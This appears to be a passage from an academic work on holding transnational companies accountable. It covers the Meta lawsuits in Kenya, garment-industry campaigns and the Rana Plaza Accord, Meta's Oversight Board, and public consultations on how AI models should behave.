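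The judges in the Rohingya case applied Section 230, which also defeats American plaintiffs, so the ruling does not prove Grant and Keohane's warning that democracies are biased against non-citizens. In August 2026 the same court let thousands of suits over social media addiction continue against Meta and others, but it did so because the companies had appealed too early (Axios, *Meta, others lose appeal to drop thousands of social media addiction lawsuits*, 2026). The unequal treatment comes earlier, when the law is made, because a refugee in Bangladesh has no vote for Congress, unlike American parents who want Section 230 changed.

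### Standards without penalties

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, call on companies to respect human rights wherever they operate and on states to give victims a remedy, but they did not create a court or complaints office. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, goes a little further with its guidelines for multinational companies. Governments that adopt them must run a National Contact Point, an office that hears complaints, offers mediation and publishes its conclusions.

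In 2013 Privacy International and other groups complained to Britain's contact point that Gamma International, a British company, had supplied spyware that Bahrain used against activists. The contact point could not establish that Gamma had supplied Bahrain, but it found that the company lacked the human rights policy and the checks that the guidelines call for. A year after its verdict, it saw no sign that Gamma had followed its recommendations. Gamma suffered only damage to its reputation, and it sold to governments rather than to consumers who might have stopped buying.

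Rohingya youth groups also used the OECD procedure. Facebook had refused their request for $1 million for education in the refugee camps. Amnesty International reported in 2022 that the American contact point was considering their complaint. Even if the groups succeeded, the office could offer only mediation and a published statement.

### Rules for entering a market

A government can also require any company that does business in its market to follow its rules, wherever the company has its headquarters. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion under EU competition law for favouring its own price-comparison service in search results, and the EU's highest court upheld the fine in September 2024. This route meets Fraser's capacity condition better than the others, because Google earns too much in Europe to leave. However, it is slow. Foundem, a small British rival, had complained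 to the Commission in 2009, eight years before the fine.

Small markets have much less of this power, and the rules mainly protect people inside the market that makes them. Companies sometimes apply a strict rule everywhere because one version of a product is cheaper to maintain, but X showed with Grok that it could restrict a feature only for British internet addresses. Grant and Keohane note that rich countries are generally more democratic than poor ones, and fear that relying on each country's own democracy could widen the gap between rich and poor countries. European regulators may become very good at protecting Europeans from foreign technology companies while doing little for people in Myanmar.

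### Suing where the harm happened: Meta in Kenya

Meta's first Facebook content moderation centre in sub-Saharan Africa opened in Nairobi through a contractor called Sama. People who worked there, and victims of Facebook posts in neighbouring Ethiopia, have brought three main suits in Kenya.

| Who sued, and when | What they allege | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Motaung, a South African former moderator, May 2022 | Human trafficking, poor working conditions, union-busting | Judge postponed a ruling due in February 2026 |
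| Two Ethiopians and Kenya's Katiba Institute, December 2022 | Facebook amplified hatred during the Tigray war | Hearing on new evidence set for 12 November 2026 |
| About 184 former moderators, March 2023 | Unfair dismissal, and a ban on a new contractor hiring them | Ruling postponed in February 2026; case before the court again on 19 October |

One of the Ethiopians is Abrham Meareg. Facebook posts accused his father, a Tigrayan chemistry professor, of links to rebels. *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) recounts that three weeks after the first post, men followed him home from his university and shot him. The petitioners want compensation for victims, and they want Facebook to stop promoting hateful posts and to employ enough moderators who know the relevant languages.

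In all three suits Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it, and it lost each time. The judges' reasons differed in ways that matter for other companies. Nothias (2026), in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*, reports that the judge in Motaung's case relied partly on Meta offering its products in Kenya and earning advertising revenue there. In the larger moderators' case, a judge called Meta the "true employer", partly because the moderators used Facebook's own software. The Macdonalds' requirement of visibility helps explain why this mattered, since Meta had a steady role in the moderators' work but their contracts named Sama.

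The High Court relied on a narrower reason in the Ethiopian case, which was that the Nairobi centre was operating when the petitioners sued. Sama stopped the work about three months later. This reasoning might not apply to a company with no such centre, but the reasoning in Motaung's case would still apply if the company earned money from Kenyan users. The company behind the medicine assistant, which reaches B only through a local firm's app, might fall outside both.

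The courts have settled much more about their own authority than about Meta's conduct. In June 2023 a judge temporarily ordered Sama to keep paying the moderators and Facebook to provide them with psychiatric care. Mediation then failed, and the moderators' lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, accused the companies of stalling. The court later refused to hold Meta in contempt. Meta lost its appeal on jurisdiction in September 2024. Rulings in both moderators' cases were due on 12 February 2026, but Justice Nduma Nderi postponed them, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). Radio Generation's *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute to court* (2026) reports that the larger case came before the court in October. By then, Motaung's suit was more than four years old.

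Less than two months after Meta lost on appeal, Kenya's government published a bill on outsourcing. In December 2024 President William Ruto said publicly that Sama had come to him about its legal troubles, and he told the company, "we have changed the law". Business Day's *Inside Kenya’s hidden deals with Big Tech* (2026) points out that the bill was still before parliament at the time. The National Assembly passed it on 19 August 2026, and in late September it was waiting for the president's signature. Internazionale's *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech* (2026) explains that the bill would make contractors answerable to their workers and in effect free companies such as Meta from liability.

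Fraser uses Habermas's distinction between the official and unofficial circulation of power, which fits these events. In the official kind, public debate influences parliament, and parliament directs officials. In the unofficial kind, private interests win over lawmakers first. Sama's visit to the president looks like the unofficial kind, though the government also had a public reason to listen, since Kenya wants outsourcing jobs and more than 200 people lost theirs when the Nairobi centre closed. Business groups and technology workers both argued their case while parliament debated the bill. The workers lost, and they could not move to another country as easily as Meta could move its business.

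The suits have also brought people together across borders. AP reported that the moderators came from several African countries. About 80 organisations backed Motaung when the companies' lawyers asked the court to stop him speaking to the press, and Foxglove, a British nonprofit, supported all three cases. Thirty more former moderators have since sued for 3.6 billion shillings (Muthoni, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*). In November 2026 a Kenyan campaign run by the Oversight Lab called for compensation and stricter rules on outsourcing (Ngugi, 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*).

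This is some evidence that a court willing to hear a complaint helps a public to form around it. The moderators already had ties before the case, since they had worked in the same place and some had tried to organise a union. The Rohingya had much more in common, including a history of persecution, but the American courts dismissed their suit before hearing any evidence.

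## Accountability through representatives: lessons from the garment industry

The Rohingya and the Kenyan moderators both asked courts for help. Garment workers supplying American and European retailers in the 1990s seldom had that option, because their governments enforced labour law weakly and the retailers were not their legal employers. Instead, unions, campaigners and shoppers in other countries put pressure on the retailers. The shoppers and the workers shared no identity and had no common debate, so the garment industry is a good test of how far people can hold a company to account without forming a single cross-border public.

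### What elections do

Kate and Terry Macdonald begin by asking what elections are for. A society could choose its rulers by drawing lots, picking experts, or picking people who match the population in sex and ethnicity. These methods might produce good rulers, but nobody else could direct them or remove them for ruling badly. The Macdonalds conclude that elections matter because they give people some control over those in power, and that another arrangement that gave similar control could be democratic too.

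Control of this kind, like the accountability that Keohane describes, needs information and a sanction. The Macdonalds separate the sanction from the signal that triggers it. In an election, voters signal that they want a government to go, and civil servants and police officers carry out the sanction by no longer obeying it. This is democratic because the officials act on the voters' signal.

When the power-holder is a foreign company, the signal and the sanction could likewise come from different people. Workers could elect representatives to say what they want, which matters because some would rather keep a bad job than risk it for higher pay. Shoppers, investors or a court could then penalize the company. Shoppers would only have to act when the workers asked and stop when they asked, and would not have to see the workers as members of their own group.

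The Macdonalds do not think elections would work for companies. One electorate can control all of a state's agencies because the agencies govern the same people, but each retailer affects a different set of workers. Each retailer would therefore need its own electoral roll and protection against fraud, often in several countries.

They also simplify the question of who should have control by including only workers. They do this because they think people around the world agree on little more than basic human and economic rights, and workers are the people whose basic rights the companies limit. They accept that a wider group with unequal stakes could not fairly settle its differences by voting and would have to negotiate, with enforceable arbitration if that failed. AI developers are an example of this harder case, since illustrators, data workers and people living near a data centre all have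 different things to lose.

### Pressure without votes in Nicaragua

The Macdonalds compared their model with interviews from 2003 and 2004 along supply chains from Nicaraguan factories to American shops. Taiwanese, Korean and American investors controlled most of the factories, which exported almost everything they made to the United States.

The first obstacle was that workers often did not know which brand they were sewing for, and most brands kept the locations of their factories secret. Campaigners searched rubbish dumps for labels and company papers, and workers smuggled labels out of the factories, though they could lose their jobs for it. In 1997 the National Labor Committee, an American campaign group, used such evidence in three television reports about factories supplying Walmart, Kmart and J.C. Penney. Workers in the reports earned a base wage of 15 cents an hour and alleged physical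 and sexual abuse.

Many companies had said that they could not control conditions in their contractors' factories. By the end of the 1990s, most of the big American brands had adopted codes of conduct for those factories, in effect admitting some responsibility. The codes did much less to improve conditions in the factories. One Nicaraguan union leader said they hung so high on the wall that workers would need a magnifying glass to read them. Auditors spent little time with workers and usually spoke to them inside the factory, where people were afraid to answer honestly.

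Nicaragua had good labour laws but could hardly enforce them. Kate Macdonald, in *Public accountability within transnational supply chains*, reports that the labour ministry had carried out 75 inspections in the country's 62 free-trade-zone factories over four years, and that the maximum fine was about $630. A manager told her that the company feared a bad name far more than a fine. Officials knew this, and threatened to tell the press about firms that kept breaking the rules. Firms' fear of how foreign customers would react therefore helped officials enforce the law in a way that fines did not.

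The campaign at Chentex, a Taiwanese-owned factory in Nicaragua, shows how much work it takes to put this kind of pressure on one factory. It lasted two years and involved thousands of people. The local union organised strikes, Taiwanese activists protested at the owner's annual meeting, and Americans picketed the shops that sold the clothes. Sixty-four members of the US Congress wrote to the American and Taiwanese presidents, and the US trade representative warned Nicaragua that it might lose trade preferences. A manager at the owner's head office recalled that unions had telephoned the chief executives of its customers at two in the morning. Some customers threatened to move their orders, while others told the company to ignore the campaign.

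Such campaigns could also hurt the workers they were meant to help, because a brand under attack might drop the factory and leave everyone there without a job. They worked better against Nike, which depends on its image, than against Walmart, which depends on low prices. Local unions nominally led the campaigns, but foreign participants often made the decisions, so the pressure on brands did not always reflect what the workers wanted.

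The Macdonalds suggest a permanent contact point, perhaps linked to the clinics and childcare centres that workers already use, where they could complain without their managers knowing. They also suggest applying freedom-of-information rules to the parts of purchasing contracts that lead to forced overtime, and changing the law so that workers could sue the retailers. A government would have to make the legal changes, but they would not need the world sovereign that Nagel thinks justice requires.

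### The remedies that proxies choose

Koenig-Archibugi and Macdonald (2013), in *Accountability-by-proxy in transnational non-state governance*, call it proxy accountability when consumers and activists hold decision-makers to account on behalf of workers and communities in poorer countries. Under beneficiary accountability, the workers and communities do this themselves. Landau and Hardy, in *Transnational Labour Governance in Global Supply Chains*, point out that the main weakness of a proxy is that the people it acts for cannot punish it. If an American shopper boycotts the wrong factory, the workers who lose their jobs cannot hold the shopper to account.

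Who judges a scheme affects which remedies it favours. In *Does it matter if beneficiaries participate in transnational non-state regulation* (Risk & Regulation), Koenig-Archibugi and Macdonald give the example of Rugmark, a scheme against child labour in the carpet industries of India, Pakistan and Nepal. Rugmark had no procedure for consulting the children or their parents. Its Indian branch spent about half its licence income on inspections and administration and the other half on social programmes such as schools. Parents wanted free schools with food, clothes and books, where teachers turned up and did not discriminate by caste. They were often sceptical of inspections and of the ban on child labour itself. If parents had been in charge, more of the money would probably have gone to schooling and replacing lost income.

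This is a judgement about what the parents would have done, since nobody ran the scheme both ways. Parents also stand in for their children, whose interests may differ from the family's need for income. Still, the example shows that a campaign with the right goal can spend its money on measures the families did not want.

Producer organisations held four of the 13 seats on Fairtrade's international board. Their representatives helped to secure a higher minimum price for coffee and a larger social premium, the extra payment that producer groups receive. Some managers in the consuming countries had opposed both increases. Because four members out of 13 cannot win a vote alone, the representatives must have persuaded other members.

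Inspection schemes also find different problems depending on who starts the inquiry. Mark Anner analysed 805 factory audits by the Fair Labor Association, an American scheme strongly influenced by companies. About 5 per cent of the violations its auditors found concerned the right to form a union, compared with a third of the complaints it received. The Worker Rights Consortium, a monitoring group that investigates workers' complaints, was six times more likely to find such violations. Anner attributes the difference to companies' interests, because checks on wages and safety protect a company's reputation, whereas unions limit what its managers can do. Part of the gap may also arise because people complain most where a dispute over a union has already begun.

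In these schemes, consumers and their agents favoured bans, inspections and labels, which shoppers can understand from a distance, while producers and workers asked for money, schools and the right to organise. A similar difference could arise over AI data work. A campaigner in California might want a developer to stop paying people abroad to sort violent images, while the workers might prefer to keep the job, with better pay and access to a psychologist.

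### Rana Plaza and the Accord

In April 2013, large cracks appeared in Rana Plaza, a building near Dhaka, Bangladesh, that contained several garment factories, a bank and some shops. The bank and the shops closed, but managers ordered several thousand garment workers back inside. The building collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people. The workers had no union that could have backed a refusal to enter. Fewer than 50 of Bangladesh's more than 4,000 garment factories had one.

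Within weeks, unions and campaign groups had persuaded a first group of clothing companies to sign the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. More than 200 companies eventually signed it, and it covered over 1,600 factories. In *Transnational Representation in Global Labour Governance and the Politics of Input Legitimacy* (2021), Reinecke and Donaghey, who followed the Accord for seven years, describe how its members ran it. Companies and unions had equal votes on the steering committee, under a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work. Independent engineers inspected the factories. Workers gained safety committees, a complaints procedure and the right to refuse dangerous work, and their representatives joined the inspections. If a factory closed, its customers had to make sure its workers got compensation and help finding other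 jobs.

The Accord was a contract, unlike a code of conduct. A union that thought a company had broken it could complain to the steering committee and then go to binding arbitration, and national courts could enforce the award. In 2016 the two global unions that had signed, IndustriALL and UNI Global Union, took two companies to arbitration in The Hague over slow repairs. Both companies settled, one for $2.3 million. The unions had a standard, inspection reports and a sanction, which made them accountability holders in Keohane's terms.

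Repairs were slow at first, and after two years factories had dealt with fewer than half of the safety problems. By 2020 the Accord reported that they had fixed about nine-tenths of those found in the first inspections. Reinecke and Donaghey credit it with ending a series of deadly factory disasters. The contract and the union votes may not fully explain this progress, because Walmart, Gap and other North American companies set up a parallel scheme without the global unions and also reported that most repairs were complete. But those companies faced the same public scrutiny, and might have done less without the stricter Accord for comparison.

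Factory owners and the government resisted the Accord. In 2020 the Accord handed its work in Bangladesh to a new council of factory owners, brands and unions. An International Accord followed in 2021 and later expanded to Pakistan. Gearhart (2023), in *Defending Democracy*, names other worker-driven agreements in Dindigul, India, and in Lesotho, and argues that such agreements also need free trade unions to check that companies comply.

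The Accord did nothing directly about wages, which some critics thought mattered most to workers, and it excluded cotton growers, weavers, and factories that did not supply its signatories. Bangladeshi workers never voted on it, and many may not have known that it existed. Reinecke and Donaghey answer that few workers in rich countries know the details of the agreements that protect them either. This is a fair reply about workers' knowledge, but less so about their control. A British union member who dislikes an agreement can vote against the officials who signed it, whereas about 96 per cent of Bangladeshi garment workers belonged to no union at the time of the collapse.

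### Unions and campaign groups

The Accord gave unions votes but included four campaign groups only as witnesses. Reinecke and Donaghey attribute this difference to how each kind of organisation comes to represent people.

| Question | Trade unions | Campaign groups |
|---|---|---|
| Who authorises them? | Members, by joining and voting | Nobody formally, though the public may support their claims |
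| How can people punish them? | By voting officials out or leaving | By criticising them or withdrawing donations |
| Whom may they neglect? | Workers outside the union and its affiliates | People whose story attracts little attention abroad |
| How do they press a company? | Mainly by negotiation | Mainly by publicity |

Bangladeshi workers can rarely hold campaign groups to account by withdrawing donations, because the donors usually live elsewhere. Unions are therefore much better representatives in principle, but those in Bangladesh were few and divided. One global union official said the Accord would never have happened without the campaign groups. These groups created the public pressure, and the global unions, which already had agreements with H&M and Zara's owner, Inditex, turned it into a contract.

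Campaign groups could also speak for people whom no union covered. Investigators for the Worker Rights Consortium photographed labels in the rubble of Rana Plaza to prove which brands had bought clothes there, so that the injured and the families of the dead could claim compensation. In another case, factory managers sacked between 20 and 30 workers over safety complaints and attacked workers at a meeting about it, and the owner then closed the factory. The workers' union did not belong to IndustriALL, which therefore had no authority to act for it. At the union's request, the Consortium helped to secure compensation and new jobs.

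Unions and campaign groups came into conflict when their obligations differed. British unions and the campaign group Labour Behind the Label planned a joint protest against the retailer Edinburgh Woollen Mill, which had refused to sign the Accord and had not paid adequate compensation for a 2012 fire that killed 112 people at the Tazreen factory. The company signed a few days before the protest. The unions called it off because their task was to strengthen the Accord, but the campaigners were angry that the victims' families still had nothing.

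A second quarrel came in 2015, when campaign groups attacked H&M over its suppliers' late repairs. They had chosen H&M because people knew the name, and they admitted it was one of the better companies. IndustriALL objected that the attack could damage a relationship that garment workers in other countries relied on. Because the campaigners did not have to live with the consequences, they could speak more freely but were less accountable.

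As with the Tazreen families, the harm to the voice-cloning victims is over and no membership organisation includes them. A campaign group may be the only representative they can get. It could publish what the victims say they want, so that others can check whether its demands match.

### What technology companies share with clothing brands

Garment campaigners could target famous brands, and Facebook and ChatGPT are at least as famous as H&M. But customers can leave H&M far more easily than they can leave Facebook. AI developers also sell much of their service to other businesses, which may put their own name on it, so the parents in B know the app but may never have heard of the company that made the model. Campaigners would also be tempted, as with H&M, to attack the best-known developer rather than the one with the worst tests.

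AI differs most from clothing in that its harms are harder to trace. Investigators found clothing labels even in the ruins of Rana Plaza, but a cloned voice on the telephone leaves no such evidence, and neither does bad medical advice once the user closes the app. A law could create something like a label by requiring every app to name its model and version and to let users keep copies of their conversations. This would help less with models whose weights anyone can download, since a fraudster would not obey the rule.

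Some of the industry's workers are already organised. Moderators and data labellers share employers, and former moderators in Kenya have acted together in court. Users have no equivalent of a union, but some belong to organisations formed for other reasons. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America, the union of Hollywood screenwriters, won a contract limiting how studios could use AI, though AI developers were not party to it. Associations of nurses, teachers and patients could make similar demands when a hospital or school buys an AI system, and members could correct their association if it misrepresented them.

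An enforceable contract would be easiest to copy for data work. A developer could promise a global union that its contractors would limit exposure to violent material, provide psychological care and accept inspections, and agree to arbitration if it broke that promise. Because there are only a few leading developers, three or four signatures would cover much of the most advanced work, whereas the Accord needed more than 200. The first signature would be hard to get because the harm to moderators builds up slowly and in private, whereas Rana Plaza killed more than 1,100 people in one morning in front of the world's press.

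Ordinary users have a contract with the company, but the company wrote it. Many American technology firms use arbitration clauses to stop customers from suing together, which is almost the reverse of what the Accord's clause did for unions. Business customers can bargain for better terms, so in B the doctors who treated the children could keep copies of the assistant's answers and ask the clinics that use the app not to renew until its maker tests it in their language.

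## Boards and citizen panels that companies set up

In 2009 Facebook began letting its users vote on its rules, with the result binding the company if at least 30 per cent of active users took part. In 2012 the company proposed to end the scheme, and about 670,000 people voted, nearly nine in ten of them against the proposal. Facebook had about a billion users by then, so a binding result would have needed some 300 million votes, and the company ended the scheme.

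Technology companies have since preferred smaller bodies. Several have asked samples of the public for advice, and Meta pays a board of experts who can overrule it on individual posts. How far such a body can hold a company to account depends on who picks its members, who sets its agenda, what it can find out and whether the company has to obey it.

### How Meta's Oversight Board works

Facebook announced the Oversight Board in 2018, while facing criticism over the Cambridge Analytica data scandal and its conduct in Myanmar. The Board chose its first cases in October 2020 and had 21 members by the end of 2025. People who think Meta wrongly removed a post from Facebook, Instagram or Threads, or wrongly left one up, can appeal to the Board after exhausting Meta's own appeals process. A five-member panel decides each standard case, with at least one member from the region the post mainly affects.

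Under the charter published by the Oversight Board (2023), Meta selected the first co-chairs and then chose the other initial members jointly with them. A committee of the Board now picks new members, and the trustees of a separate trust formally appoint them. Anyone may suggest a candidate, but users have no vote, and Meta appoints the trustees. The trustees cannot remove a member because of a decision about content.

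The trust also protects the Board's funding. Facebook paid in $130 million for the first six years, according to Lawfare's *General Documents*, and the company cannot take that money back. A ruling that Meta dislikes therefore does not affect the Board's funding until the money runs out and Meta decides whether to give more.

The Board chooses its own cases, but only from the kinds that Meta allows. Its bylaws (Oversight Board, 2025) exclude private messages, everything on WhatsApp, and posts that Meta blocked because they broke a country's law. The Board can order Meta to restore a post, remove it or change a label such as a warning screen, but it cannot order Meta to change how Facebook ranks posts. The Rohingya and the Ethiopian petitioners complained about ranking in court.

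The Oversight Board also takes very few cases. In 2023 it received nearly 400,000 appeals and issued about 50 decisions. Its *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* lists case numbers up to at least 47 for 2026. Under its charter, members are to look for cases that could guide later decisions, as a constitutional court does, but this means almost everyone who appeals gets no hearing.

Board members judge posts by Meta's own policies and values, though they also rely heavily on international human rights law. Meta can rewrite those policies at any time. In January 2025 it dropped its bans on calling gay people mentally ill and describing women as property (The Star, *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul*, 2025). The Board replied in April with 17 recommendations. By then critics were asking what the Board was for, since Mark Zuckerberg had once said that Facebook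 should not make so many important decisions about speech on its own (Engadget, *The Oversight Board will weigh in on Meta’s new hate speech policies*).

Meta must give an Oversight Board panel the post, its history and the reasons for the original decision. Under the bylaws, the panel can ask for more information, such as how many people saw the post, and Meta "may" provide it. In *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Board's review of its first five years, members admit that the Board "never gets as much access or influence as it would like". They learned from a whistleblower's disclosures about cross-check, a programme that gave posts by Meta's most prominent users extra reviews before removal.

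### What Meta does with the Board's decisions

Meta has to carry out a ruling on a post unless doing so would break the law. It must also consider whether it can apply the ruling to identical posts in a similar context. Meta must reply publicly within 60 days to recommendations about its wider policies, but it can reject them.

Some of the Board's recommendations have helped people far from California, including protesters in Iran, who had no court or regulator that could have won them the same changes. During the 2022 protests there, Meta was removing posts with a slogan that can mean either "death to Khamenei" or "down with Khamenei". The Board argued that protesters were using it as political rhetoric, and Meta agreed to allow it. Instagram posts containing the slogan then rose by 29 per cent across the same accounts, groups and pages. Meta also now tells users when it has removed a post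 at a government's request and, unless the law forbids it, which government body asked.

The cross-check inquiry shows how the Board can help outsiders even when it cannot give orders. Meta admitted to the Board that "a lack of governance" had let some users escape enforcement. The Board made 32 recommendations. By Meta's own figures, the time to resolve 90 per cent of the cases in its cross-check queues fell by 96 per cent between late 2022 and the first half of 2023. The public would have known much less about the programme if nobody had been entitled to question the company.

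How often Meta follows the Oversight Board's recommendations depends on how one counts. The Board's five-year review says that Meta had implemented 75 per cent of more than 300. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) gives 74 per cent for "implementation or progress". Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* gives 80 per cent of 326, but includes recommendations that the company is only exploring. In an appendix for the second half of 2025, Meta listed 13 recommendations on policy and enforcement as complete and 47 as in progress. The appendix probably leaves out work that Meta had finished earlier, so it does not disprove the higher figures, but it suggests that recommendations still in progress account for a good deal of them.

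Meta's acceptance of a recommendation can mean little. In 2023, after a case about Brazil's presidential election, the Oversight Board asked Meta to create a framework for measuring how well it protected elections and to publish the results. Meta confirmed in June 2025 that it had done what the Board asked. The Board called this a step forward but had not seen the framework in use. In October 2026 the Board's co-chairs complained that Meta still published no figures showing whether its election measures worked (Oversight Board, 2026).

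They were reacting to two new failures by Meta, which had removed an Instagram account belonging to No Kings, an American protest movement, shortly before the midterm elections, and had restricted the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, while he was running for re-election. The Board could criticise Meta for both, but its normal procedure allows 90 days to select a case and another 90 to decide it. A faster procedure takes at most 30 days, but the co-chairs can use it only if Meta refers the case or consents.

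### The Board's position in 2026

The Board's work has expanded even as its funding has fallen. In 2026, in its first ruling on a disabled account, it upheld Meta's permanent ban on an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers who had threatened a journalist, but it criticised Meta for telling people too little about why they have lost their accounts (LatestLY's *Meta Oversight Board Criticises Opaque Account Suspension Process*). It also ordered Meta to take down a fake video of a British local politician that contained hate speech against refugees (the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*).

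In April, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported, from unnamed sources, that Meta had cut the Board's funding significantly and had signalled further cuts for 2027 and 2028. Meta had told members that it might stop paying after 2028, and it was referring fewer cases to the Board. A month later, Meta added $13 million to keep the Board running through 2028. CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028* reported that Meta had promised at least $30 million a year for three years in 2024, so the new sum is less than half of one year's funding under that promise. In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, Carozza, a co-chair of the Board, welcomed the payment and thanked Meta's leaders for accepting a level of scrutiny that other companies had not.

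The Board would like to work for other companies, which would make it less dependent on Meta. But no other platform has joined, and Meta has so far declined to proceed with a process to formalise such work (GigaLaw's *Meta's Oversight Board Considering Changes Based on AI*). In July 2026 the Board published a study of how leading AI models, including one of Meta's, restrict speech, and it kept Meta out of the research. Carozza warned of "censorship by proxy that goes across borders" (Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*). The Board cannot compel AI developers to act on its findings.

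An AI developer that copied the Board's rules would also exclude cases about private messages, and nearly everything a chatbot writes is private. The parents in B could not have appealed to such a board about a wrong dose unless its founders had designed it quite differently.

### Asking the public about AI

Companies have also asked ordinary people how AI systems should behave. These programmes differ a good deal in whom they asked and how.

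| Programme | Who took part | What the company did with the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Community Forum on virtual worlds, 2022 | More than 6,000 people in 32 countries | Published them and said they would inform its policies |
| Meta's Community Forum on chatbots, 2023 | About 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | The same |
| Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Trained a test model on them, and later added one principle to the rules for its commercial models |
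| OpenAI's grants for democratic inputs to AI, 2023 | Ten teams, with $100,000 each to try out methods | Set up a small team to continue the work |
| OpenAI's survey on model behaviour, 2025 | More than 1,000 people in 19 countries | Changed some passages of its published rules for models and rejected other changes |

Meta worked with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which uses a method called deliberative polling. Researchers recruit a sample that resembles the population and survey its members' opinions. The participants then read balanced briefing material, discuss it in small groups and question experts, and the researchers survey them again. A control group answers the same questions without any discussion, so comparing the two groups shows the effect of the discussion.

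In the 2023 forum, most participants thought it acceptable for chatbots to use a person's past conversations and to behave like humans, as long as people knew about it. Meta chose the subject, and the questions were based on the assumption that the company would offer chatbots. A different organiser might have asked whether Meta should train them on its users' posts. A similar forum followed in 2024 in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. In 2025 the Stanford lab organised a joint forum for several companies on AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, with participants from the United States and India.

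Anthropic's experiment involved the public more directly in making a model. The company trains its models partly with a set of written principles that it calls a constitution. During training, the model compares its own answers with the principles, and answers that fit them better are rewarded. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles and vote on one another's proposals through an online tool called Polis. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. Researchers combined the most widely supported statements into a public constitution. It overlapped with about half of the company's own constitution and put more weight on impartiality and on access for disabled people.

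The researchers then trained one model on each constitution. The two models performed about equally well on language and mathematics tests, and the one trained on the public constitution showed less bias across nine social categories, such as age and disability. This is good evidence that public input need not make a model worse. It is weaker evidence of what the public wants, because the organisers had looked for participants who already knew something about AI, and they decided how to merge the statements. When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in 2024, it added a principle on disability rights that came from the experiment. All the participants were American, though the company sold its models in many other countries.

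In *Public Constitutional AI*, Abiri (2024) argues that a constitution written by a company cannot give an AI system legitimate authority. One reason, which he calls the political community deficit, is that the company makes political choices for everyone that no self-governing community has debated and adopted as its own. He would have the citizens of each jurisdiction draft a constitution through assemblies and public hearings, and would require developers to use it in training every frontier model that operates there.

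Unlike the company programmes, Abiri's proposal would replace an invitation with an obligation. But it relies on political communities that already exist, so it would leave out the parents in B if their country were too small to make a developer train a separate model. A country with a large market could insist on its own constitution, while smaller countries would probably get whichever version the developer had already made. He also admits that his argument assumes constitutional training works as developers claim.

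### Whether strangers in different countries deliberate well

These programmes contain less cross-border deliberation than their lists of countries suggest. Participants in Anthropic's experiment voted on statements without talking to one another, and OpenAI's respondents in 2025 individually ranked a model's answers. Meta's participants did talk, but each small group needed a common language, so Germans and Brazilians met in separate groups. Researchers could compare the results afterwards, but participants did not have to answer arguments from the other country. The Grok dispute also consisted of separate national debates about the same company.

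The best evidence comes from EuroPolis, a deliberative poll that researchers, rather than a technology company, ran in 2009. They brought about 350 randomly chosen people from all the member states of the European Union to Brussels, where interpreters allowed people with different languages to discuss immigration and climate change in the same small groups. Marlène Gerber and colleagues later coded what participants had said and found that some ordinary citizens met every standard of good deliberation, and that people changed their minds more often when others gave reasons. However, working-class participants were less likely to contribute to a high standard of debate.

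EuroPolis suggests that people can reason together without sharing a language or a strong identity. Its participants had interpreters, moderators, briefing papers and a free weekend trip to Brussels, which few people arguing about a technology company will have. They also came from countries with common institutions, so a meeting of users from Indonesia, Nigeria and the United States would be a harder test.

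Kymlicka's doubts concern sacrifice, and no participant in any of these projects had to give anything up. A German could agree with a Brazilian about chatbots without losing anything or having to live under a rule she had opposed. Organisers could test whether participants would accept a sacrifice by giving a panel real money to distribute, such as a compensation fund for people a model has harmed in several countries, and watching whether the members who lost the argument accepted the result. A company would learn more from this than from another survey.

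### A public in the making, or a substitute for one

Defenders of these bodies see them as early institutions that others can build on. In *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, written for Meta, Turner (2026) calls the Board a model that regulators and platforms around the world are increasingly looking to. Meta has an interest in saying so, and no other platform has adopted the model. But the idea also has some support from outside Meta. Kuyper and Dryzek's point that states generally came before nations suggests that an institution can help to create the people it serves, and the Kenyan courts seem to have helped the moderators to organise.

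The Board shows some signs of this. It has received more than 11,000 public comments on its cases, and its published reasons give campaigners in many countries a common set of arguments. Its trust also funded the launch of the Appeals Centre Europe, a Dublin body where people in the EU can challenge several platforms' decisions. Still, 11,000 comments in five years is very few for services with billions of users, and many came from researchers and organisations. Steffek's complaint about courts and ombudsmen applies here too, because users appeal one at a time and usually don't learn who else has the same grievance.

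*Two Trusts and a Court* (Akanbi and Hill, 2023) gives a less generous account of why the Board exists. It compares the Board's founding documents with those of a data trust that Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, proposed for a smart-city project in Toronto. It argues that both companies had lost public trust and borrowed legal forms to win it back. Facebook sought the trust of academics, campaign groups and possible regulators, whom it consulted at workshops around the world in 2019. This argument explains the Board's emphasis on speech, which mattered greatly to those groups, better than it explains the Board's later rulings that embarrassed Meta.

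In *Public and Private Power in Social Media Governance*, Rachel Griffin criticises what she calls the multistakeholderist response to platform power, which tries to increase the influence of civil society through transparency and consultation. In her view, this makes platforms answer only to other private actors and leaves unchanged the laws and concentrated markets that give them power. She also objects to the European alternative of holding platforms to the legal principles that bind public authorities, because those principles restrain states that are presumed to be democratic, and a company can follow all of them without serving the public interest.

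Much of this is true of the Oversight Board. Users did not choose its members, Meta funds it, and Meta can rewrite the rules it applies. When Meta loses a case, it restores or removes a post and pays nothing, so the only real penalty is embarrassment. The panels on AI have even less power because they disband after participants complete the final questionnaire.

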